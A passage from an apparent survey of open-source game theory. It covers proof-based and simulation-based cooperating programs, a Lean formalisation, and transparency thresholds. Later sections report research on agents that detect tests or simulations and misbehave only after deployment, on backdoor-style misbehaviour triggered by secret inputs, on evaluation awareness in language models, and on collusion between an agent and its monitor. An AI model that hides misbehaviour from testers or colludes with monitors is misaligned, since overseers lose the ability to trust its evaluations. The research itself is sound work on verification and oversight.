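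But these agents act on a conditional statement, and proving it is not the same as proving that the opponent will cooperate. In PA the difference is harmless because, by Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x only when it also proves x. Under a looser notion of belief, Löb's theorem might fail, and then something else would have to protect the agents from exploitation.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues see this as a flaw and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

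The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. Suppose PrudentBot is examining FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails, so PrudentBot has to prove that PA contains no such proof. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including DefectBot's cooperation. Proving that the search fails therefore requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. So PrudentBot runs its second test in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both tests, it wouldn't cooperate with its own copies.

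The table gives the move that each program makes, assuming no limit on proof length.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| CooperateBot | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| An exact copy | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| The same program, worded differently | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The last row shows the main advantage over exact-copy tests. Adding a space to an opponent's code or rewriting it in another programming language makes no difference to FairBot or PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that programs of this type treat two opponents alike whenever PA can prove that the two behave alike. FairBot and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other, although they follow different rules. They don't need a general test of whether two programs behave alike, because they defect when there is no proof that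 an opponent will cooperate, even if it would in fact cooperate.

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program checks only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Such a program can't distinguish the two because both provably cooperate with it.

Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Their example is a person with a cold, who could stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always "cooperates", and nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. The example works because few people care about the welfare of viruses. A firm that honours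 its contracts even with people who cheat also behaves like CooperateBot, and PrudentBot would take advantage of the firm too.

No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible one. For any two programs of this type that behave differently, a third cooperates with one and defects against the other, so an opponent can punish any rule a designer picks.

### A generous program that does worse

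Critch and colleagues also studied CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will defect. By the same argument from soundness, CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

Two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, so they do worse than two DupocBots, the opposite of what one might expect. If there is a proof that CupodBot defects against itself, both copies find it and defect. Such a proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem then implies that it exists. For both programs, the outcome depends on which kind of proof makes the program depart from its default move. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to open themselves to inspection should first switch from a policy like CupodBot's to one like DupocBot's. In the blog post *osgt is weird*, Critch calls such results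 "super weird" and argues for much more research before people build many agents that can read and write code.

Another of their programs searches for a proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". For large k, it cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself, even though two copies might seem bound to wait for each other forever. Neither program is exploitable.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. A symmetry argument seems natural because swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, but the proof system itself might not be symmetrical. For example, if it represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, swapping them could lengthen a proof or invalidate it.

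Duclaux and colleagues solved this with a symmetrical proof system. They added two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof then produces another valid proof of the same length.

When DupocBot and CupodBot meet, DupocBot plays some action a and CupodBot some action b. Exchanging cooperation and defection everywhere, in the programs and in the proofs they search, turns each program into the other, so the match is the same with the players' seats swapped. Every move has also flipped, so the program that played a is now CupodBot and plays the opposite of a. Since CupodBot plays b in this match, b must be the opposite of a. One program therefore cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 3, while CupodBot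 gets -1. In this proof system the result holds for every k.

It also shows that DupocBot doesn't keep the promise "I will cooperate if you do", because it defects against CupodBot, which cooperates. DupocBot's code guarantees only the weaker commitment "I will cooperate if I find a short proof that you will." A designer who overlooks this difference will build agents that cooperate but whose cooperation DupocBot can't prove, and DupocBot will defect against them.

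### Checking the theory by machine

Even specialists have mispredicted what such programs do. Critch and colleagues defined a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". They posed its behaviour against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, it defects against every opponent. If there is a short proof that the program defects, then "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" is also provable, because its condition is false. The program finds that proof and defects. This is another self-fulfilling prediction, and by Löb's theorem it comes true whatever the opponent does.

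Duclaux and colleagues therefore checked their theory in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every step of a formal proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and about 96,000 of the lines deal with internal necessitation. The researchers wrote the definitions and the statements to prove, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Readers don't have to trust the AI, since Lean checks its proofs, but they do have to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

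The project covers twelve programs, which make 78 pairs if each program is also paired with a copy of itself. It settles the outcome for 69 pairs. The outcomes for the other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic.

One of the nine involves a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot, it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove, within k symbols, that no such proof of up to k symbols exists.

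A search can't always certify that another search of the same size fails. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false, so in a sound system it finds none and defects. A certificate of the same size showing that this search fails would also prove that the program defects, so the search would have found it.

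Whether DupocBot and the program just described can both cooperate depends on how long a certificate has to be. Suppose the system has to prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. It can always do so by checking every possible proof up to that length, but this takes a very long time. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this claim has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether a proof of about n symbols exists. If none does, DupocBot defects against the program, which cooperates and gets -1.

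PrudentBot runs into the same problem. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with a limit of k on both its searches, answering a question that Critch and colleagues left open. But whether this version cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on the unsolved problem. It can't add an axiom, as PrudentBot does when it moves to PA+1, because all its searches use the same system. Giving the second search a much higher limit might work, because the proof that a search fails does exist at some length.

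Duclaux and colleagues also used the outcomes to simulate evolution among eight of the programs, with those earning above-average payoffs becoming more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and a program that imitates how its opponent treats CooperateBot. When the researchers added two programs that each defect against one particular opponent (DupocBot, in one case), 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. These results assume the pessimistic answer in the open cases. Under the optimistic answer, 95.9% of the eight-program populations reached full cooperation. The results also depend on which programs are in the pool, which did not include PrudentBot, a program that exploits CooperateBot.

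An earlier and smaller formalisation suggests that AI can produce much of this analysis without help. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers nine programs, which make 45 pairs. People first proved the outcomes by hand. An AI pipeline that turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into theorems checked in Lean then re-proved 40 of the 45 on its own.

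### Limits of the method

Duclaux and colleagues describe DupocBot's search for a proof as finite but impractical, and they worked out what it would do by proving theorems about it. None of the other projects found the outcomes by running it either. The simplest search tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^40 strings of length 20, and useful proofs are far longer.

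Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search does not affect the theorem. If both agents try the right proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. Checking a proof takes time roughly proportional to its length, so the prover could also find the proof in advance and hand it over. That seems a good answer for two agents whose designers expected them to meet, but a weaker one for strangers, who may need a new proof for each partner. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DupocBots with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer, and left building them as an open problem.

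The two agents also need compatible proof systems, though not identical ones. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that both systems can prove everything in some common core for which Löb's argument works, and that the core can prove that they can. In their example, one FairBot's axioms include "PA is consistent" and the other's include "PA is inconsistent", and the two still cooperate.

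The second FairBot, however, has a false axiom. Suppose its opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the opponent will defect, but this FairBot can "prove" that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and loses. A shared core is enough for the agents to cooperate, but each agent's own system must be sound to protect it from exploitation.

Disclosure has to be as complete as it was with CliqueBot. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program like DupocBot can lose its protection from exploitation if it has only partial information about its opponent.

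The code also has to be simple enough to reason about. DupocBot rewards partners whose cooperation is easy to verify, but it defects against an agent whose code is too tangled to check, even if that agent would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues regard the reward for easy verification as an advantage because it gives designers a reason to write clear programs.

Neural networks are an extreme case of tangled code. Critch and colleagues argue that the theorems need only a few abilities, such as deriving beliefs from other beliefs and reasoning about the effort this takes, and that any highly general reasoner would benefit from them. That is a reason to look for similar effects in AI systems, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular one. The programs in the Lean projects are all short and written for the purpose. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to connect them with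 large networks, and hope that research into how networks compute their outputs will help. *Lean-Verified Handshake*, another paper on cooperation between AI agents, says that opaque language-model agents can't use methods based on reading each other's source code.

A language model's weights and the software that runs them are still a program, so DupocBot could take them as input. But it would defect even against a model that was certain to cooperate if no proof of that cooperation was short enough to fit within its limit.

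## Running a copy of the other agent, and what it costs

An agent that has the other's code can run a copy in the situation the two are about to face and see what it does, without understanding the code or proving anything about it. Running a copy is the most direct form of detailed modelling, since the copy contains all of the other agent's internals.

The simplest program of this kind runs the opponent's program, with its own text as the input, and makes whatever move that program returns. This works if only one player does it. An opponent facing this program gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it does best to cooperate. If both players submit this program, neither ever finishes, because each new copy has to run another before it can answer.

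### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke the loop with a biased coin toss:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent's program on this program's text
           and make the same move
```

Suppose two copies of this program meet and ε is 0.05. Each run has a 5% chance of stopping the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the move of the run it simulated, so both players always cooperate. A chain has 1/ε = 20 runs on average, including the real one, though 0.6% of chains have more than 100. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

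Would cheating pay? Let the opponent cooperate with probability p. The ε-program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 - ε)p. In the payoff table, a player gains 3 whenever the other cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating itself, so the opponent's average payoff is

3[ε + (1 - ε)p] - p = 3ε + (2 - 3ε)p

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 2. The programmer can therefore choose from a wide range of values for ε.

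| ε | Average runs in a chain | Payoff to a program that always defects | ε-program's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | -0.05 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.015 | -0.005 |

So the ε-program is slightly exploitable, unlike DupocBot, and cutting the loss tenfold makes the chain ten times as long. But the ε-program isn't affected by the spacing or wording of its opponent's code, and it works even when nobody can interpret that code.

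It also cooperates with CooperateBot, which PrudentBot would exploit. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld doubted that this is much of a flaw. He argued that a rock with "cooperate" written on it is safe to exploit, but a strategist who submits CooperateBot may have picked it at random from a list. That list might also contain a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, and anyone who exploits CooperateBot will do badly against that program. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people enter plenty of badly written programs in real tournaments. Oesterheld agreed that a competitor there should mostly try to exploit them.

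### Three players and shared random numbers

With three players, each program has two opponents to run. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 others on average, those start an average of 3.61 in total, and the average number keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that the chance of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 - ε), or about 5% here.

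The remedy is to settle the depth in advance. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Those copies have lower counts, so the process has to stop. Many of the runs are duplicates, which a program can skip if it stores its results. With three players and ε = 0.05, that leaves 57 different runs on average, whereas without storage the expected running time is infinite.

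If all the programs read the same public list, they can sustain any outcome that gives every player a higher average payoff than the others could hold that player to. Tennenholtz reached essentially the same range of outcomes, including unfair bargains, with programs that compare texts, but here the players don't have to submit identical code. They do have to agree on the list and on ε. According to Oesterheld, programs with slightly different values of ε still halt, but the theorem no longer covers their behaviour.

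Some outcomes become impossible if each program has only a private list. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a pirate who hires a lawyer alone can't stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects three quarters of the time. The other two simulate it with their own random numbers, and the program can use its randomness so that each of them catches it at most three quarters of the time, however many copies they run. They catch it independently, so they both hire the lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages at least 10.75, which beats the 10 from cooperating. Punishing by defection doesn't work either, since the first pirate still averages at least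 10.66. Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that use each other's code only by running it can't sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness, provided they don't punish by refusing to halt.

This form of the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have the problem. Each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, 3 from the other's cooperation and -1 from its own, so a punishment works without anyone else joining in. Cooper and colleagues showed that in all games with such payoffs, private randomness is enough to sustain any outcome the players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

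In other games, simulation by one side alone helps. Suppose a sender can keep $3 or hand it over, which doubles it to $6, and the receiver then either keeps everything or returns $4. The receiver submits a program that returns the $4, and the sender's program tests it before deciding. If the sender runs one test, the receiver can do better with a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time, averaging $2.25 instead of $2. If the sender runs two tests and hands over the money only when the program returns the $4 in both, any chance of keeping everything lowers the receiver's average.

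### When each simulation costs money

The sender's tests were free, but *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) puts a price on such tests. In its example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble invest it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects theft and walks away, so both get nothing. Bobble then shares enough code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do.

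Alice won't simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always be honest and she would be wasting $7,000. If she never did, Bobble would steal. In the equilibrium where they do business, both choose at random, and each one's rate leaves the other indifferent:

- If Bobble steals with probability d, trusting blindly costs Alice $100,000 × d on average, and simulating costs her $7,000. These are equal when d is 7%.
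- Honesty earns Bobble $25,000, and theft earns it $150,000 if Alice trusts blindly. These are equal on average when she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. A bad equilibrium remains, in which Bobble usually steals and Alice leaves without checking.

How often Alice simulates Bobble depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If each simulation subtracted half as much from her own payoff, she would simulate just as often and Bobble would steal half as much.

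In some games, the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, barring ties between payoffs, letting the first player simulate the second creates an equilibrium that is better for both in every such game, provided simulation takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two founders could build a successful company together, and one would then choose a password to protect the profits. If the other could simulate that choice and steal the money, the first wouldn't agree to the venture.

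### Agents that randomise unpredictably

In that model, a simulation reveals the exact move, even if the AI picks it at random. An AI with a hardware random-number generator could prevent this. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the simulator learn only the probabilities. In its version, Bob offers Alice an investment that a robot will manage. Honesty earns each of them $20,000, theft moves $100,000 from Alice to Bob, and simulation costs $2,000.

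Suppose Alice simulates the robot and finds that it steals 1% of the time. She will still invest, because she profits on average. She will invest with any robot that is honest more than five sixths of the time, so Bob has no reason to submit a better one. But at that threshold Alice's expected profit is close to zero and doesn't cover the $2,000 cost of simulating. She stops simulating, Bob's robot steals, and the only equilibrium is for her not to invest.

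The ε-program copes with random opponents because it must copy the move from a single run, so an opponent that defects a little more often gets a little less cooperation back. But Alice can choose what to do after she sees the result, and Bob exploits her willingness to overlook some theft.

Alice does better if she can also trust Bob partially. Suppose partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot is honest and costs her only $25,000 if it steals. Bob now has to keep the robot honest about 88% of the time, or Alice will switch from full to partial trust. At that rate, full trust earns her about $5,900 on average, which is more than the simulation costs. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob still has an 8% chance of submitting a robot that always steals, and Alice sometimes skips the simulation and trusts partially. The researchers proved that simulation helps in a broad class of games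 with such intermediate options, if full trust is valuable enough to the simulated side. Simulation can also help in some games that require both trust and coordination. Unpredictability protects the founder with the password, who can generate it at random.

Simulating an agent fails if the agent can tell it is being simulated. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a tester who deploys an agent only if it behaves well in every trial. A badly behaved agent's chance of passing shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. If it misbehaves 10% of the time, its chance of passing is 35% with ten trials but only 0.5% with fifty. An agent that recognises the trials can pass all of them and misbehave afterwards. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer expect this to become harder to prevent as AI agents become more capable. They also warn that the other side could hand over fake code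 or change the code after sharing it.

### Is a proof cheaper?

Andrew Critch argued in 2023 that two parties can reach an agreement with much less computation by writing arguments or proofs about each other than by simulating each other. Nested simulations run out of memory, while a proof that uses Löb's theorem or Payor's lemma establishes the agreement in a few lines. Critch was writing about civilisations too far apart to communicate, where each simulation would have to cover a whole society.

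The ε-program shows that nested simulations don't have to overflow. Filan pointed out to Oesterheld that they can still be wasteful, because the proof that two FairBots cooperate has a fixed length, while the chain of simulations gets longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld mostly agreed. For two short programs whose programmers already know the proof, Critch is probably right.

The comparison looks different for agents built on neural networks. Twenty runs of a language model take about twenty times as much compute as one, and a pair willing to lose more to defectors could set ε at 0.5 and use only two runs. Nobody knows how to write the corresponding proof about the model, so its length hardly matters. The compute for a run leaves out the risk of executing a stranger's code. Critch's argument also counts only the work a proof takes once someone has it, and finding one can take far more.

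Another reply to Critch is that the inner simulations don't have to be real. A program could run its opponent once and put a stand-in, such as a fixed answer of "cooperate", wherever the opponent would start its own simulation. The blog post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes two attempts at this. In the simpler one, a program checks how its opponent treats CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. But an opponent can tell which program it is facing, so it can cooperate with CooperateBot to pass the test and defect in the real game.

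In the more careful attempt, the program edits a copy of the opponent's code. It substitutes "cooperate" for every call that computes the program's move against the opponent, then checks whether the edited code could still defect. This correctly approves the ε-program, which can't defect after the edit. However, two copies of the editing program defect against each other. Neither contains such calls, so the edit changes nothing and the check is inconclusive.

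The edit can also remove the cause of a defection. One test case in the post is a program that simulates its opponent for one second, copies the answer if it gets one, and defects otherwise. With stand-ins in place, the simulation always finishes in time, so the program passes. In a real game, the simulation may take too long, and then the program defects against a partner that has just approved it. The ε-program can exceed the same time limit when its chain runs long. A reader of the post suggested giving each program a budget of computing steps, part of which it could pass on to the simulations it starts.

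Mixing proof and simulation looks more promising. Oesterheld suggested that a program could analyse the code before running it. When both programs are ε-programs, a fairly simple analysis shows that every chain of simulations ends in "cooperate" and that every level copies that result, so neither program needs to run the chain. This analysis is a small proof, and a program that can't complete it can simulate instead.

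Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two kinds of program can also cooperate with each other. The program from Critch and colleagues searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Against the ε-program, this proof is short, because the ε-program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. The proof-searching program finds the proof and cooperates. If the ε-program simulates its opponent, it runs it once, with no nesting, and gets "cooperate" back. That run includes the opponent's whole proof search, so the ε-program still has to do that computation.

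## How much of an agent must be visible for cooperation to hold

Comparing texts, searching for proofs and running copies all require the other agent's whole program. Outsiders usually know much less. They may be able to send an AI agent test questions, or they may know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory of program games to cover such partial knowledge, and measured how much knowledge a set of simple programs needs to cooperate.

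### Beliefs in place of source code

In one model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each candidate program. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief each possible opponent produces. If every opponent produces the same belief, it gives no information about the opponent, and the players are in the ordinary game. They are in a program game with full access to code if the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty.

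To choose a single move, a program works out whether it would cooperate with each candidate if it were certain of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities it assigns to the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, the "caution parameter".

Suppose the belief about the opponent is 50% DupocBot, 30% CooperateBot and 20% DefectBot. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a short proof that its opponent will cooperate. It would therefore cooperate with DupocBot and CooperateBot but not with DefectBot, and the probabilities of the first two add up to 80%. It cooperates if α is 0.8 and defects if α is 0.9.

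Unlike the original, this version of DupocBot can be exploited. If DefectBot induces the belief above, a DupocBot with α at 0.8 cooperates and gets -1. Its proofs are still sound, but they are about the candidate opponents, and the real opponent may be one that DupocBot considers unlikely.

### Deviations that leave no trace

An undetectable deviation is a change in an agent's behavior that doesn't affect anything the other side observes. In the model, a player has undetectable deviations if it can replace its program with one that makes any move it likes and still produces the same belief on the other side. This must hold for every program the player might start from and every belief that program might receive.

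Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria produce exactly the outcomes that are equilibria of the original game. (The theorem covers players who each pick one program, not those who choose among several at random.)

Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player could do better by changing only its own move. That player can submit a program that makes the better move and looks the same from outside. The other program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move. The player has then gained by switching alone, which can't happen in an equilibrium. Each player's move must therefore already be its best reply to the other's, so the two moves are an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, if two moves are an equilibrium of the original game, each player can submit a program that always makes its own move.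 Neither program reacts to the other, so a player gains no more by switching programs than by switching moves.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only stable outcome. The proof also shows that a cooperative deal fails if either player has even one undetectable way to defect, because defecting would earn that player 3 instead of 2. This is true even if the other player is completely transparent.

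A verifier can test any evidence by asking whether an agent that was going to defect could also have produced it. Evidence that two agents share a base model fails this test, since a developer can train one copy to defect.

### What black-box tests miss

In a black-box test, the verifier sends inputs to an agent and sees only its outputs. The agent could behave differently on every untested input without changing any test result. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish the real interaction from a test.

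Tests can also miss bad behaviour that nobody intended. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. If a share ε of test inputs triggers the bad behaviour, catching it with probability 1 - η requires about ln(1/η)/ε random tests. For example, if one input in 1,000 triggers it, a 95% chance of catching it requires about 3,000 tests.

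As with simulated trials, no number of tests is enough if the agent can recognise them. Srivastava also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an agent could misbehave only on inputs that carry a secret code. Such an agent could misbehave in every real deal, yet a tester without the key would have almost no chance of telling it from a safe agent, whatever inputs the tester chose.

Language models carry information that could help them recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. For every model, it scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that the models act on the difference. But in one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the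 model remarked too often that it was in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that recognising a test can distort a model's behaviour in either direction, since the model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

A verifier could disguise its tests as real deals, or hide them among real ones. This should be easiest for small, routine deals. An agent that waits to cheat until one very large deal would be harder to catch, because such a deal is hard to fake convincingly.

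### How much transparency eight programs needed

The theorem covers the case where the other side can observe nothing useful. Duclaux and colleagues studied the range between that and full access to code in an experiment with eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate their opponents. One of the four, TitForTatBot, makes whatever move its opponent makes against CooperateBot. Another, OBot, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

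With a behavioural signal, two programs count as close if they make the same moves against most of the eight opponents. With a code signal, they count as close if a few edits would turn one program's code into the other's. In both cases, the belief gives the most weight to the true program and less to programs further from it.

The transparency level t is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, or three yes-or-no answers, so t = 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. The researchers raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and recorded the first value at which an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared.

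| Caution α | Behavioural signal | Code signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With behavioural signals and α at 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. The same happened at every other caution level. Below the threshold, populations settled into mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled among four programs and cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium even at full transparency.

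At α = 0.5, a program can cooperate while being mostly wrong about whom it faces, because it only has to place its opponent in the group of programs it would cooperate with. By the researchers' formula, a DupocBot that meets its own copy at the behavioural threshold gives only about 31% probability to the truth. It gives another 14% to TitForTatBot and 5% to CooperateBot, which brings the total for programs it would cooperate with to 50%.

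The same calculation at α = 0.8 and t = 0.48 gives a total of about 73%, so two DupocBots defect against each other. TitForTatBot sustains cooperation instead. At full transparency, OBot can exploit TitForTatBot, but here the blurred signal makes OBot look so much like DefectBot that TitForTatBot defects against it. More information therefore does not always help a particular program, even though it helped cooperation overall.

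The visibility that supports cooperation can also support collusion, for example between an AI agent and another AI that is supposed to monitor it.

An experiment with eight toy programs can show that cooperation doesn't always require full access to code, and that a small increase in visibility can shift a whole population towards cooperation, but it can't establish how much visibility real agents need. The amount needed also depends on the kind of signal. Code signals need less transparency than behavioural ones when caution is low, and more when caution is high.

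The results also depend on which programs are available. At any level above zero, the true program is the likeliest candidate in the belief it produces. A program that cooperated whenever its own copy was the likeliest candidate would therefore sustain cooperation at t = 0.01, because any other program would produce a belief in which that other program was likeliest. None of the eight programs works this way. The experiment measures how much information these particular rules need, which may be far more than the minimum any rule would need. Real signals would be less convenient, however, because an observer usually sees one noisy result rather than exact probabilities.

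Some of the outcomes depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths, and the table assumes the pessimistic answer. Under the optimistic answer, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, then disappear and return as transparency increases.

### A single similarity score

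In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each agent sees only one number, which measures how much the two agents' decision rules differ. In the paper's simplest example, each player picks a threshold θ, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. The observed difference is |θ₁ - θ₂| plus random noise between 0 and 1.

If both players choose θ = 1, the observed difference never exceeds 1 and both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the true difference becomes 0.1. Its agent now cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time. The other agent still has a threshold of 1 and defects 10% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player saves 1 by defecting and loses 3 when the other defects, so on average this player gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, and would do better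 to keep its threshold at 1. Cheating fails because a player can't make its agent defect more without also making it less similar to its partner, which then defects more too.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that a single number can support all the cooperative outcomes that full transparency can. In the proof, the number is 0 if the opponent submitted exactly the agreed rule and 1 if it submitted anything else, so whoever computes it has to check both rules as strictly as CliqueBot would. The agents reveal less to each other, but they have to trust the source of the number. The number also has to depend on how the agents behave, because if it reflected only which company built each agent, either player could defect without changing it.

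Similarity has an advantage in fairness over program equilibria, which allow very lopsided deals. If the similarity measure is symmetric and rates copies as the most similar, then under some further conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. This is because a player who was doing worse could submit a copy of the other's rule. The result covers symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts from the two moves, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

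Getting neural networks to learn such rules was harder. The researchers built a more complex dilemma in which full defection scores -5 and full cooperation -1. Networks that learned only by responding to each other ended at or near full defection in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random networks. Partial cooperation was the outcome in 26 of these runs, and the average score across all 28 was -2.77. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the practice stage, but became less cooperative when they trained against each other.

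Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) found a similar obstacle in *Parametric Open Source Games*, where agents have full access to each other's parameters. In their simplest model, each agent has one adjustable number, and a higher number makes it more likely to cooperate. The other agent's number has the same effect, but γ times as strong. Suppose both agents start out cooperating half the time. If one raises its number slightly, each unit of extra cooperation lowers its payoff by 1 and brings γ units of cooperation from the other agent, which raises its payoff by 3γ. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3. But when the agents also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response, they didn't reliably find the cooperative solution. Access to another agent's parameters is therefore not much use to a learner that hasn't yet found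 a reason to respond to them.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can read code and predict what it will do without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how accurate these predictions are. They asked each model whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84.2% with every name in the code scrambled. The models were less accurate on programs that use randomness.

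The best model judged most programs correctly but still misjudged about one in eight. It is therefore not a sound check, because a builder who knows which programs it misjudges can submit one of them. The task was also easier than a program game, because the opponent was fixed and simple.

In the main experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play ten-round matches of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players on a grid can collect coins of their own colour or take the other player's. Each pair of agents played ten matches, called "meta-rounds", in a row. Before writing a new program, a model could study its opponent's previous one, and the programs could read each other's code as they ran. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where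 it helped. They repeated the experiment ten times.

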